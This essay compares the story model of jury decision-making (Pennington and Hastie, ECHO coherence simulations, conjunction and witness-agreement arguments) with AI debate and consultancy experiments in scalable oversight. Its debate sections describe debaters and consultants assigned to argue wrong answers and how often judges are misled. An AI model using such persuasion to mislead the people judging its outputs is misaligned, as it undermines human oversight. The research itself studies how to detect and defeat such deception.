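# Narrative coherence, persuasiveness and truth in jury trials and AI debate

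## Two kinds of judge who must choose between rival accounts

Jury trials and AI debate are both ways to decide a question of fact when whoever decides it cannot look into the matter directly. Jurors did not see the events in dispute, and in the best-known experiments on AI debate, the judge has not read the story that the question is about. Both listen to partisans who know more than they do and want a particular answer, and both must choose between rival accounts. A fact-finder is anyone in this position, whether a juror, a trial judge sitting without a jury, or the person or AI model that judges a debate.

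Research on jurors and research on AI debate developed separately. Starting in the early 1980s, the psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie developed the story model, the theory that jurors make sense of evidence by turning it into a causal story and then match that story to a verdict. In 2018, AI researchers took up debate as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. Both bodies of research bear on whether narrative skill brings a fact-finder closer to the truth or leads them away from it.

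### The jury trial

In a common-law jury trial, the trial judge rules on the law and the jury decides the facts. Practice differs between countries, but the order in the US federal courts is fairly typical. Each side may begin with an opening statement outlining what it expects the evidence to show. The prosecution (in a civil case, the plaintiff) calls its witnesses, and the other side cross-examines them. The defendant may then call witnesses. Next, the lawyers make their closing arguments and the trial judge instructs the jury on the law. The Ninth Circuit's *1.11 Outline of Trial*, a model text for federal courts in the western United States, allows either order for these two steps. The jury then deliberates, and in a federal criminal case its verdict must be unanimous.

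Witnesses can testify only about what they saw, heard or tested, so jurors don't hear the evidence in the order the events happened. Hastie and Pennington (1996), in *The O.J. Simpson Stories*, describe the evidence as a historical puzzle whose pieces come in a jumbled sequence. It has gaps where no available witness was present, and it often includes little about anyone's motives, partly because the rules of evidence exclude such material. Putting the pieces together is largely the lawyers' job. The *Handbook for Trial Jurors*, which the Administrative Office of the United States Courts publishes for federal trial jurors, says the main purpose of closing argument is to present the evidence "in logical and comprehensible order".

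The murder trial of the former American football star O.J. Simpson, which ended in 1995, shows how differently the two sides can argue a case. The prosecutor Marcia Clark built her closing argument around a timeline in which Simpson parted from his houseguest at 9:36 p.m., attacked his ex-wife and her companion at about 10:15, and was back at his door by 10:54. The defence could draw on several stories, including that professional killers had committed the murders, police officers had planted blood, and careless technicians had contaminated the samples. It did not have to settle on one, and the jury acquitted Simpson.

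Legally, all this arranging is an aid to the jury and has no weight of its own. Under the Ninth Circuit's *6.7 What is Not Evidence*, a model instruction for criminal juries, the lawyers' opening and closing statements may help jurors to interpret the evidence but do not count as evidence, and where a lawyer's version of the facts differs from a juror's memory, the memory prevails. Jurors may not read about the case or visit the scene on their own. They work from a restricted set of materials, and most of the help they get in making a whole of it comes from people with a stake in the result. (A federal trial judge may also summarise the facts, but the jury need not accept the summary.)

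### AI debate and consultancy

People can train an AI system by judging its answers, but only as long as they can tell good answers from bad ones. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a game to address this problem. Two AI agents receive a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge reads the exchange and decides who won. The game is zero-sum, and training pushes each agent to maximise its own chance of winning. The judge's instruction might be "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

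Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge sees only this single line of argument, not a full list of each place's merits, and it continues until one agent has no reply that it expects to change the judge's mind. The scheme depends on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question to be tested in each setting.

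They also thought legal argument a useful analogy, since experts in court explain difficult matters to lay jurors. But they noted that a lawyer has to argue the client's side, while debating agents may choose their answers, and may even choose the same one, so neither is forced to lie.

Experimenters have mostly given up that freedom because, as Irving and colleagues pointed out, honesty is the winning strategy if an honest debater beats every liar. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) therefore assigned one human debater the correct answer to a question about a short story and the other a wrong one. This makes their debates more like trials than the 2018 game was. The judge, who cannot read the story, begins by giving a probability for each answer. The debaters write their opening statements without seeing each other's and then take turns.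 Each turn can be up to 750 characters long, including up to 250 characters of quotes that the software has verified are in the story. After each round, the judge revises the probabilities and decides whether to continue, and may also ask questions.

A scoring rule encourages the judge to report honest probabilities and end the debate promptly. The judge's score is log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the probability finally placed on the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge prolonged the debate. Moving from 90% to 95% on the correct answer raises the score by about 0.08, slightly more than the 0.05 penalty for another round. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used language models as debaters and fixed the length at three rounds, with both sides writing at the same time. In a variant called interactive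 debate, the judge could comment or ask a question after each round.

Michael and colleagues devised consultancy as a comparison for debate. The judge still sees two possible answers but talks to a single expert, the consultant, who has a 50% chance of having to defend the wrong one. The consultant gets twice the space per turn, so each round contains as much argument as in debate. The design is meant to represent a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training models on people's ratings of their outputs, in which raters who cannot tell true answers from false ones train a model to *sound* truthful. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likens consultancy to everyday use, in which a person questions one model and then decides whether to accept its answer. The structure is the same, but nobody assigns an ordinary chatbot the wrong answer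 half the time.

That 50% chance makes consultancy a weak baseline for debate, as *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) acknowledges. According to *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025), the finding that debate does better means only that hearing both sides is better than hearing just the wrong side half the time. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) includes a fairer comparison, "double consultancy", in which the judge reads a case for each answer but neither advocate sees the other's. If debate still does better than double consultancy, the difference is due to rebuttal.

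### Coherence, persuasiveness, evidential support and truth

People who call a case "strong" may mean that it is coherent, persuasive, supported by the evidence or true. An account is coherent if it is complete, does not contradict itself and fits what the listener believes about how the world usually works. It is persuasive if fact-finders side with it. The evidence supports it to the extent that this evidence would be less likely if a rival account were true. An account is true if things happened the way it says, regardless of what anyone believes or can show.

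An imaginary murder shows how coherence, persuasiveness and truth can differ. Troop (2023), in *Jury Decision-Making*, sketches two stories about the death of Y. In one, X was short of money and killed Y for the inheritance. In the other, Z framed X, because a murderer cannot inherit from the victim and Z was next in line. Both stories are coherent, with a motive, a plan and an outcome. If we add evidence that X's fingerprints are on the knife and that a neighbour saw X leave the house that evening, the first story is better supported, because the second requires Z to have obtained a knife with X's prints on it and X to have happened to visit that night. A jury that distrusts the police may still find the second more persuasive. Both stories may also be false. Perhaps a burglar came in an hour after X left and picked up a kitchen knife that X had used at dinner. The true account would then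 be the least coherent of the three because it depends on coincidence, which in Hastie and Pennington's terms makes a story less complete and less convincing.

### Known and unknown answers

Researchers who study real juries can observe little beyond persuasiveness. The verdict shows which side prevailed, but researchers typically do not know whether the defendant was guilty, and the cases where they do know are atypical, as the statistician Bruce Spencer noted in a 2010 seminar abstract, *Estimating the Accuracy of Verdicts in Criminal Trials when Truth Is Unknown*. Spencer's earlier paper, *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts* (2007), offered a partial solution. Researchers ask the trial judge what verdict they would have given, and estimate the jury's average accuracy across many cases from how often the two agree. This method does not assume that the judge is right, but it cannot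 identify which verdicts were wrong. Experiments with mock jurors, who give verdicts on simulated cases, allow more control. An experimenter can strengthen or weaken the evidence and see whether the verdicts change accordingly, but for an invented crime there is usually no fact of the matter beyond the evidence itself.

Debate experiments have ground truth, meaning that the experimenter knows the correct answer independently of what the judge decides. Michael and colleagues used hard questions about science fiction stories from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset. Every annotator with unlimited time to read the story had answered these questions correctly, and most of those with only 45 seconds had got them wrong. General knowledge barely helps the judge because the stories are fiction, and judges' opening probabilities were between 45% and 55% in 91% of the debates. Judge accuracy is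 the share of questions on which the judge picks the correct answer.

When researchers know the correct answers, they can measure persuasiveness and accuracy separately and see whether they move together. To measure persuasiveness, Khan and colleagues count how often the judge picks the answer a given debater defends, then swap the debaters' sides and average the two figures, so that no debater benefits from being assigned easier answers. This calculation doesn't require knowing which answers are correct. The closest equivalent in the courts is a prosecutor's conviction rate, but no one can rerun a real trial with the lawyers swapped, and a prosecutor who wins often may just be bringing stronger cases. Khan and colleagues found that accuracy rose as debaters became more persuasive, but fell as lone consultants became more persuasive.

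In Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute objected that the AI debate tests used questions with clearly right or wrong answers, whereas many real questions are grey. A jury may have to decide whether a man meant to kill or whether a doubt is reasonable, and no hidden text contains the answer.

Jurors and debate judges also work with different evidence. A verified quote is certain to be in the story, while a juror has to work out whether a witness is lying or mistaken. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) repeats an earlier criticism that verified quotes and privileged access to the text limit how well such experiments can test debate's theoretical advantages. Its experiment measures each judge's accuracy on the relevant sub-topics before the debate, as a baseline for judging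 what the debate changed.

Even genuine evidence can mislead if a partisan selects it. Irving and colleagues ran a small test in which two programs debated which handwritten digit an image showed, before a third program, the judge, that could not see the image. Each debater claimed a digit, and they took turns revealing single pixels, six in all, which they could not falsify. From six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the pixels, the honest one won on 88.9% of the images. The successful lies clustered on a few digits, and it was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8. Irving and colleagues suspect this was because of the rules, which let debaters reveal only lit pixels, so the honest one could not point to the dark spot where an 8 would have had a stroke.

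### The popular claim about jurors

In the story model, jurors judge a story by how well it explains the evidence as well as by its coherence. Hastie and Pennington's *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior* lists the grounds of a juror's confidence, and the first is how far the story explains the evidence that credible witnesses presented. They call this coverage, and in the Simpson article they name coverage and coherence as the two principles that govern whether a juror accepts a story at all. Coherence, as they define it there, already includes consistency with the evidence that the juror believes. A popular version of the model makes the stronger claim that jurors choose the most coherent story and not the one that the evidence supports best. Some of Hastie and Pennington's wording encourages this reading, since *Implications of the Story Model* also says that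 jurors will usually accept one story as more coherent than the others and focus on it. But the popular claim is also hard to reconcile with *Jury Decision Making*, a review of the research, which concludes that juries generally do a good job of weighing the evidence.

Hastie and Pennington argue that, compared with an ideal evaluator, jurors give too little weight to the credibility of sources and to the strength of the inferences that lead from the evidence to a conclusion. Checking how much of the evidence a story covers does not correct this, because a story can account for an item of evidence without the item making the story any more probable. For example, the story that X was framed accounts for the fingerprints, because in that story Z arranged for them to be there. Simon (2004), in *A Third View of the Black Box*, argues that jurors' view of the facts and their conclusion influence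 each other, so the evidence can come to seem more favourable to the chosen verdict than it is.

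## How the story model says jurors reach a verdict

According to Pennington and Hastie, a juror builds an explanation of the evidence during the trial and bases the verdict on that explanation, so the evidence affects the verdict only indirectly. They think other people who must understand a complicated situation before acting do the same. For example, a general works out the state of the battlefield before choosing a tactic, and a doctor forms a picture of the patient's condition before choosing a treatment. Pennington and Hastie call this general theory explanation-based decision making. The story model applies it to jurors, whose explanations usually take the form of narratives. Troop calls the story model the most popular psychological theory of how juries decide.

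In the story model, jurors first build a story from the evidence, then learn from the judge's instructions which verdicts are possible and what each requires, and finally look for the verdict that best fits the story. Because the instructions usually come at the end of the trial, jurors have to build most of the story before they know which facts are legally decisive.

### The killing of Alan Caldwell

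For *Representation and Inference in Juror Reasoning* (1980), Pennington and Hastie showed sixty people from a Boston jury pool a three-hour filmed re-enactment of a real murder trial, *Commonwealth v. Johnson*. Each person then gave a verdict and talked aloud about the case.

On the afternoon of the killing, Frank Johnson and Alan Caldwell were drinking in Gleason's Bar and Grille. A woman asked Johnson for a lift and he agreed. This angered Caldwell, who pulled out a straight razor and threatened to kill him. Johnson left and went home to his wife and six children. At some point he put his fishing knife in his pocket. Late in the evening his friend Dennis Clemens came round and suggested a drink at Gleason's. Johnson told him about the quarrel and was reluctant, but they went, and checked for Caldwell's car near the bar before going in. About an hour later Caldwell arrived, and he and Johnson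 ended up on the pavement outside. Caldwell punched Johnson and knocked him against a wall, Johnson drew the knife, and Caldwell died of a knife wound.

The two sides disputed the rest. Johnson testified that Caldwell had threatened him with the razor again and lunged onto the knife. Some witnesses saw no razor, and the pathologist later found it in Caldwell's back pocket. The prosecution argued that Johnson had gone home for the knife and come back to kill Caldwell. Johnson said he often carried the knife and had taken it from one of his children that afternoon. The jurors could choose between first-degree murder, second-degree murder, manslaughter and not guilty by reason of self-defence.

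### Turning testimony into a story

To make a story out of this, jurors need knowledge of similar events, or what they take to be knowledge, and a sense of what a complete story contains. Witnesses supply neither. Hastie and Pennington describe the sense of a complete story as an episode schema, a general pattern for purposeful human behaviour. An initiating event leads a person to form a goal, the goal leads to actions, and the actions have consequences. The schema also includes accompanying states, such as fear or anger. Any part of an episode can itself be an episode. The quarrel at Gleason's is the initiating event of the Johnson story, but it also has its own initiating event (the woman's request), action (the threat) and consequence (Johnson leaves).

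The schema lets jurors notice what is missing. In the Johnson case, the testimony covered the actions fairly well, but only Johnson could testify directly to why he went back to the bar, and he had a strong motive to give an innocent answer. Jurors had to infer his goal from what he did.

Juror 128, who chose first-degree murder, inferred that Johnson wanted revenge partly by imagining being in his place. If someone had threatened this juror with a razor, the juror would have gone back to the same bar only for revenge, and Johnson did go back. The juror also reasoned that Johnson knew about the razor from the afternoon, so he must have expected Caldwell to have it that evening, and one friend is not much help against a razor. A person who returns to a dangerous place without much help may well be looking for revenge. The juror considered whether Johnson had gone back out of pride, but rejected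 the idea because pride would not have required a knife.

Juror 109, who chose not guilty, relied more on ruling things out. Johnson had been to the park with his family, come home and eaten supper, which suggested to the juror that he was calm and not out for revenge. The juror reasoned that if he had gone home to get the knife for revenge, he would have gone straight back to the bar. The juror thought Johnson carried the knife because he was afraid of Caldwell, who was big and a known troublemaker. Johnson returned to the bar because Clemens asked him to and because he liked going there.

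Several of these steps would count as fallacies in a logic textbook. People carry knives out of fear but also for other reasons, so Johnson's carrying a knife does not show that he was afraid. Pennington and Hastie classified the inferences using a scheme by the psychologist Allan Collins, in which many supposed fallacies count as reasonable under the right conditions, with varying degrees of certainty.

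The two jurors' stories contain almost the same episodes: the threat, the time at home, the taking of the knife and the return to the bar. They differ in how the jurors connected them. Juror 128 saw a single chain of events, in which the threat humiliated Johnson, he planned revenge, and he took the knife and returned to the bar as part of that plan. Juror 109 saw two chains. In the first, the threat frightened Johnson and he meant to stay at home, out of trouble. In the second, Clemens turned up with a suggestion unrelated to the quarrel, and Johnson took the knife to scare Caldwell off if they met. The jurors themselves supplied nearly everything that separates murder from acquittal in this case.

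### Learning the verdicts and choosing one

Jurors usually hear the legal definitions once, in abstract language. Hastie and Pennington suggest that a juror stores each verdict as a list of features concerning the identity of the person responsible, their mental state, the circumstances and the actions. The law may require all the features on a list or only some of them. Everyone agreed that Johnson's knife killed Caldwell, so the verdict depended mainly on the other features, especially Johnson's mental state.

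In the last stage, the juror compares the accepted story with each verdict's list of requirements. Pennington and Hastie (1986), in *Evidence Evaluation in Complex Decision Making*, call the closeness of the match its goodness of fit. A plan for revenge formed before the return to the bar fits the premeditation that first-degree murder requires. Juror 109's story, in which Caldwell hits Johnson and pulls the razor before Johnson stabs him, fits self-defence. Some of this matching takes deliberate thought, such as deciding whether being pinned against a wall amounts to being "unable to escape". If the story does not meet every requirement of a verdict beyond reasonable doubt, the juror will probably presume innocence and return the default verdict of not guilty.

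Jurors also use stories to understand the law. Under one self-defence instruction, a defendant had to "exhaust all means to avoid combat". Jurors imagined what a person who obeyed this instruction would have done, and compared that with what the defendant did. Many concluded that he should never have been at the scene of the fight, and so had lost the right to claim self-defence. Hastie and Pennington call this reading inappropriate. Citing V. L. Smith's *Prototypes in the Courtroom* (1991), they add that many people hear "kidnapping" and think of a stolen child and a ransom note, and that conviction rates are lower for kidnappings that do not fit this script. A juror with an accurate story of the events can therefore reach the wrong verdict because of a mistaken idea of what the crime usually looks like.

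### Accepting a story and being confident in it

A juror may build more than one story. Hastie and Pennington use the term "certainty principles" for the criteria that determine which one the juror accepts and how confidently. Whether the juror accepts a story depends on how much of the evidence it covers and on its coherence, which has three components.

A story is consistent if no part of it contradicts another part or any evidence the juror believes. It is plausible to the extent that it matches the juror's knowledge of how things typically happen, so a juror who cannot imagine someone returning to the bar for a quiet drink will find Johnson's account implausible. It is complete if it has all the parts of the episode schema, connected by motives and plans. A prosecution story in which Johnson kills Caldwell for no apparent reason would be incomplete, even if it explained all the physical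 evidence.

Consistency is defined only in terms of the evidence that jurors believe, so a juror can always make a story more consistent by deciding that a witness is lying. Coverage does little to prevent this, because "the witness is lying to protect a friend" also explains the testimony to some extent.

A juror will be less confident in even the best available story if its coverage or coherence is low, or if it is not unique. A juror who finds both the revenge story and the fear story coherent, for example, will believe each of them less. Confidence in the verdict also depends on goodness of fit. A juror may be certain of what happened outside Gleason's and still not know whether it was manslaughter or second-degree murder.

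Many criminal trials contain only one story, because the defence attacks the prosecution's account without offering its own. Hastie says in *The Role of "Stories" in Civil Jury Judgments* (1999) that the juror's confidence in such cases depends on how coherent the story is and how well it fits the verdict category.

### Weighing items one by one

Other theories treat the verdict as a calculation over separate items of evidence. In a linear averaging model, each item *i* has a value *sᵢ*, for how far it points towards guilt, and a weight *wᵢ*, for how much it counts. The juror's belief in guilt is the weighted average, Σ*wᵢsᵢ* / Σ*wᵢ*. In a Bayesian model, the juror starts with some odds of guilt and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each new item, which is the probability of seeing that item if the defendant is guilty divided by its probability if the defendant is innocent. In both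 models, each item raises or lowers the juror's running estimate of guilt.

According to the story model, jurors work out what happened and then choose a verdict, rather than keeping a running total of the evidence. An item of evidence means little until it has a place in the story. Johnson's knife, for example, indicates a plan in one story and fear in the other. A model that gives the knife one fixed value and adds it to the values of the other evidence cannot capture this difference.

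Bayesian models are more flexible, because the probabilities can depend on anything else the juror believes. Suppose a juror starts at even odds that Johnson wanted revenge, and thinks there is a 90% chance that he would have carried a knife if he did and a 30% chance if he did not. The likelihood ratio is 3, so learning that he carried a knife raises the odds of revenge to 3 to 1. Another juror, who believes that Johnson usually carried the knife, may put the second probability at 80%. For this juror the ratio is 1.125, and the knife hardly changes the odds. Bayes' rule takes such probabilities as given. The story model is partly a theory of where jurors get them, so the two approaches conflict less than they seem to over what the evidence means. They still differ on the order in which jurors do things and what they keep in mind as they do them.

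Hastie judged in 1999 that linear models had described jurors' decisions better than Bayesian models. He thought both were useful for summarising the overall judgement at a more abstract level than the reasoning itself. Hastie and Pennington also suggested that algebraic and cognitive models could complement each other. They were less convinced by explanations based on jurors' personalities or mental shortcuts, which they found fragmentary, though they had seen signs of both in parts of jurors' reasoning.

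### Computing coherence with ECHO

The linear and Bayesian models have the advantage of being exact. Pennington and Hastie did not define their criteria formally, and Byrne (1995), in *The Convergence of Explanatory Coherence and the Story Model*, complained that any story is therefore open to several interpretations. Researchers could show that a juror's story agreed with the verdict once they knew the verdict, which made the theory more descriptive than predictive. Byrne proposed to fill this gap with ECHO, a computer program by the philosopher Paul Thagard.

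Thagard developed ECHO to model how scientists choose between theories, but he saw early on that it might apply to juries. Thagard (1989) notes that to convict someone of first-degree murder, jurors must believe that the defendant had a prior intention to kill. He adds that, for Pennington and Hastie, whether jurors believe this depends on how coherent the prosecution's story is compared with its rival.

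*Probabilistic Networks and Explanatory Coherence* (Thagard, 1997) describes the program. Each proposition is a node in a network, with an activation between −1 (complete rejection) and 1 (complete acceptance). Positive links join a hypothesis to whatever it explains, and join hypotheses that together explain something. The more hypotheses an explanation needs, the weaker these links are, so the program favours simple explanations. Negative links join propositions that contradict each other or compete to explain the same thing. Observations have a positive link to an evidence node whose activation is always 1. This gives them some credibility of their own, but the network can still reject them.

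All other nodes start at 0. At each step, the program works out the net input to node *j*, which is the sum of its neighbours' activations multiplied by the weights of the links:

net*ⱼ* = Σ*ᵢ* *wᵢⱼ* *aᵢ*(*t*)

It then updates every node at once:

*aⱼ*(*t*+1) = *aⱼ*(*t*)(1 − θ) + net*ⱼ*(1 − *aⱼ*(*t*)) if net*ⱼ* > 0

*aⱼ*(*t*+1) = *aⱼ*(*t*)(1 − θ) + net*ⱼ*(*aⱼ*(*t*) + 1) otherwise

The decay θ pulls each activation back towards zero, and the last factor in each line keeps it between −1 and 1. The program repeats the update until the activations stop changing. Thagard's default values are 0.04 for positive links, −0.06 for negative links and 0.05 for decay.

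A small network shows how this works. Poston (2021), in *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence*, uses one with two pieces of evidence and two competing hypotheses, where the first hypothesis explains both pieces and the second explains only one. A much simplified version of the Johnson case has the same structure:

- E1: Johnson had a knife with him.
- E2: Johnson went back to the bar.
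- H1: Johnson wanted revenge. (Explains E1 and E2.)
- H2: Johnson wanted a drink with his friend. (Explains E2 only.)

The special evidence node brings the total to five nodes. Activation first reaches E1 and E2, then spreads to the hypotheses. H2 rises slightly at first because it explains the return to the bar. But H1 rises faster because it gets support from both E1 and E2, and the negative link between the two hypotheses then drives H2 below zero. With Thagard's default values, H1 settles at about 0.51 and H2 at about −0.17.

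Poston solves problems of this kind without the activation rule, by comparing the ways of dividing the propositions into accepted and rejected and counting the links that each division respects. Accepting H1 and both pieces of evidence while rejecting H2 respects three links. Accepting only H2 and E2 respects two. (Accepting all four propositions also respects three, but at the price of believing both rival hypotheses.)

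If H2 also includes Johnson's claim that he usually carried the knife, it explains E1 too. The two hypotheses then have identical links, and both settle at about 0.34. In ECHO, this lack of uniqueness lowers the revenge story's activation by a third, even though the defence has given no reason to think the story false.

Byrne built much larger networks from the stories of jurors 109 and 128, turning each event into a node and each causal connection into a link. Juror 109's story had 26 propositions and juror 128's had 19. Byrne then added nodes for the four verdicts, their features and 19 pieces of testimony, some of which contradicted each other. The program's decision was the verdict with the highest final activation, and in both cases it matched the juror's.

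| Final activation, testimony included | Juror 109 (chose not guilty) | Juror 128 (chose first-degree murder) |
|---|---|---|
| Not guilty by self-defence | 0.40 | −0.54 |
| Manslaughter | −0.40 | −0.28 |
| Second-degree murder | −0.09 | 0.49 |
| First-degree murder | 0.03 | 0.57 |

This is modest support. For juror 128, first-degree murder scored only 0.08 higher than second-degree murder. The jurors told the stories Byrne used after reaching their verdicts, so the verdicts may have influenced the stories. Byrne also had to decide how to connect the stories to the legal categories. The simulation shows that, according to ECHO, someone who believes juror 128's story should convict, but it doesn't explain why juror 128 came to believe that story and juror 109 did not. Byrne acknowledged that two jurors were a small sample, and that the case for ECHO would be stronger if the stories each juror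 rejected proved less coherent than the ones they accepted.

All of Johnson's testimony ended with positive activation in juror 109's network, while nearly all of it ended below zero in juror 128's. The program had no information about Johnson's honesty and accepted or rejected his testimony according to how well it fitted the rest of the story. Connecting the stories to the testimony also raised total coherence from 0.37 to 0.59 for juror 109 and from 0.49 to 0.78 for juror 128, although the two stories support opposite verdicts.

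### Limits that Hastie and Pennington state

Hastie and Pennington see a similar weakness in real jurors, whom a consistent and plausible story can distract from the credibility of the sources and the strength of the chains of inference. (One sentence in their paper has jurors being "sensitive" to the strength of those chains, presumably a slip for "insensitive".)

The prosecution's argument that the knife points to a planned murder depends on a chain of three inferences: that Johnson put it in his pocket because of the threat, that he meant to use it if he met Caldwell, and that he meant to kill. If each step is 80% likely given the ones before, the chance that all three are true is only about 51%. In a story, the same steps form one smooth episode, and each makes the others seem more natural. Hastie and Pennington therefore advise trial judges to put more emphasis in their jury instructions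 on how to assess witnesses and chains of inference.

They also limit the model's scope. Their research dealt mainly with typical criminal trials, and they had not studied cases likely to arouse prejudice or strong emotion, such as those involving extreme violence, race or politics. Even in ordinary cases, a few mock jurors did not seem to carry out all the model's stages.

The Simpson trial falls well outside those limits, and Hastie and Pennington called their discussion speculative when they applied the model to it. They maintained that the model would have predicted the acquittal given enough information about the jurors and the evidence, much as a physicist could predict whether a goblet will shatter given enough information about the glass and the throw. They may be right, but that information would have to include which stories the jurors would find plausible, which is already most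 of what needs predicting.

Later work on civil cases suggests that jurors carry out the first stage more consistently than the others. Hastie (2008), in *What's the story?*, reports a small study in which twenty students each read a case and decided whether a company was liable for punitive damages. Fifteen relied mainly on a narrative summary of the evidence, and only one fully considered every element the instructions required for liability. Hastie concludes that the model is best seen as a framework, and that a typical juror goes through some of its steps and skips others.

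Trial judges may reason somewhat differently. Hastie and Pennington observed four judges working through two of the trials they had shown to mock jurors. Like the jurors, the judges summarised the evidence as a story, but they knew in advance which facts the likely verdicts would depend on and looked for them. They also spent much more time than the jurors on the credibility of witnesses and the strength of inferences. At the end, they seldom checked the story against the legal elements one by one, and instead compared it with cases they remembered. For example, a judge might say that the case was a typical barroom brawl and so could not be first-degree murder. This was only a pilot, with four judges and no systematic comparison, and Hastie and Pennington still expected judges to be susceptible to a well-formed narrative.

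## Whether a coherent account is more likely to be true

The story model explains how jurors come to accept a story, but the story they accept can still be false. Their preference for coherent stories helps them find the truth only if coherent stories are more often true, and psychologists, philosophers and legal scholars disagree about when that is so. Adding detail to a story can make it more coherent but less probable. However, agreement between independent witnesses can be strong evidence that their accounts are true.

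### Detail and probability

Two claims can never be more probable together than either is alone, because whenever both are true, each is true. This is the conjunction rule, and Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed that people often break it. In their best-known problem, respondents read about Linda, who is bright and outspoken and cared about social justice as a student, and decide whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. In one version, 85% chose the feminist bank teller, according to Charness, Karni and Levin (2010). Tversky and Kahneman argued that people make this mistake because they judge by resemblance. Linda's description fits a feminist bank teller better than a bank teller, even though there are fewer feminist bank tellers than bank tellers.

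In an experiment described in the online essay *Conjunction Fallacy*, one group of forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would then break off relations. The second group gave higher estimates. Each group saw only one statement, so neither could misread it by contrast with the other, as respondents may have done if they took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. However, Tversky and Kahneman found the mistake much less often when they asked about numbers of people rather than probabilities.

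Tversky and Kahneman open their paper with examples of uncertainty, including the guilt of a defendant. In the Johnson case, a prosecutor could say only that Johnson went back to the bar to kill Caldwell. Or the prosecutor could add that the threat humiliated Johnson, that he brooded over it at home, and that he put the knife in his pocket before going back. The longer version has a motive and a plan, so it is more complete in the story model's sense, and most people would probably find it more convincing, but it cannot be more probable. Small doubts accumulate, as in the argument about Johnson's knife. If a story has five elements and each is 90% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

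The conjunction rule does not imply that jurors should prefer the shortest story. It compares a story with a shorter version of itself, whereas the defence usually tells a different story with doubtful details of its own. A verdict can also be right even if some details of the story are false. The jury could be wrong about whether Johnson picked up the knife before or after supper, for example, and still be right about what he intended. The chance that the legally necessary elements are true is therefore at least 59% in this example, and it may be much higher.

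### Agreement between witnesses

The philosopher C. I. Lewis argued in 1946 that several unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story can make the story practically certain, even if nobody would believe any one of them alone. Olsson (2005), in *The Impossibility of Coherence*, gives an example in which the witnesses report different things. One dubious witness puts John at the scene of a robbery, another says he has a gun, and a third says he deposited a large sum in his bank account shortly afterwards. The reports fit together so well that most people would conclude John did it.

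The arithmetic is easiest when the witnesses all report the same fact. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a man was at the scene, and that each witness is three times as likely to report seeing him if he was there as if he was not. One report raises the chance to 25%, a second to 50%, a third to 75% and a fourth to 90%.

These figures assume that the witnesses are independent. Olsson defines this to mean that, whether we suppose the man was there or suppose he was not, learning that one witness reported him doesn't change the probability that the other did. If the second witness repeats what the first one told her, she would say the same thing whether or not the man was there, and the chance stays at 25%. Each witness must also have some credibility, because reports that are just as likely when false as when true add no evidence, however many there are.

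Witnesses can lose their independence without meaning to deceive anyone, for example by discussing what they saw with each other or by answering the same leading question. And if a lawyer interviews ten people but calls only the three who agree, the jury sees more agreement than there was.

For the same reason, the coherence of a lawyer's closing argument is much weaker evidence than the coherence of several witnesses' testimony, because one person composed the argument to be coherent. Olsson warns against the "propositional fallacy" of treating coherence among mere propositions as if it were coherence among reports. Much of a juror's story consists of mere propositions, such as the motives that jurors supplied for Johnson. Jurors chose these motives to fit the testimony, so the good fit is not agreement between two sources.

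### Why no measure of coherence always tracks probability

Even with independent and partly credible witnesses, more coherence does not always mean more probability. Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, consider a set of *n* reports from sources that are independent and equally reliable, but not perfectly so. Let *aᵢ* be the probability, before anyone reports anything, that exactly *i* of the *n* claims are false. Let *x* be the probability that a source reports its claim if the claim is false, divided by the probability that it does so if the claim is true. Reliability is then *r* = 1 − *x*, and the probability that all the claims are true, given the reports, is

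*a*₀ / (*a*₀ + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + … + *aₙxⁿ*)

Bovens and Hartmann compare two sets of three claims. Both have a 5% prior probability of being true as a whole.

| Prior chance that 0, 1, 2 or 3 claims are false | Probability that all are true if *r* = 0.9 | If *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First set: 5%, 30%, 10%, 55% | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Second set: 5%, 20%, 70%, 5% | 0.65 | 0.15 |

When sources are reliable, two or three are unlikely to be wrong at once, so the main risk is a single false claim, and the second set is more probable. When sources are less reliable, several could well be wrong at once, and the first set is more probable. So if we call the first set more coherent, the more coherent set is less probable when *r* is 0.9, and if we call the second more coherent, it is less probable when *r* is 0.5.

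Bovens and Hartmann conclude that four plausible principles cannot all be true: coherence applies to sets of claims of any size, any two sets can be ranked by coherence, coherence depends only on the probabilities of the claims, and more coherence means more confidence when the reliability of the sources and the prior probability of the whole set are held equal. For sets of only two claims, holding these two factors equal removes the conflict.

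Olsson's own proof needs just two witnesses who say the same thing. Each witness is either fully reliable, with probability *r*, or no better than a random device that makes the claim as often as its prior probability *h* would suggest. If both make the claim, its probability becomes

(*h* + *r*(1 − *h*))² / (*h* + *r*²(1 − *h*))

If each witness has only a 10% chance of being reliable, agreement between two witnesses raises a claim with a prior probability of 5% to about 35%, and one with a prior of 40% to about 52%. If the chance is 50%, the claims rise to about 96% and 89%, so the claim that was less likely at first is now more probable. Two witnesses answering at random would seldom agree on something so unlikely, so agreement on it suggests that the witnesses are reliable.

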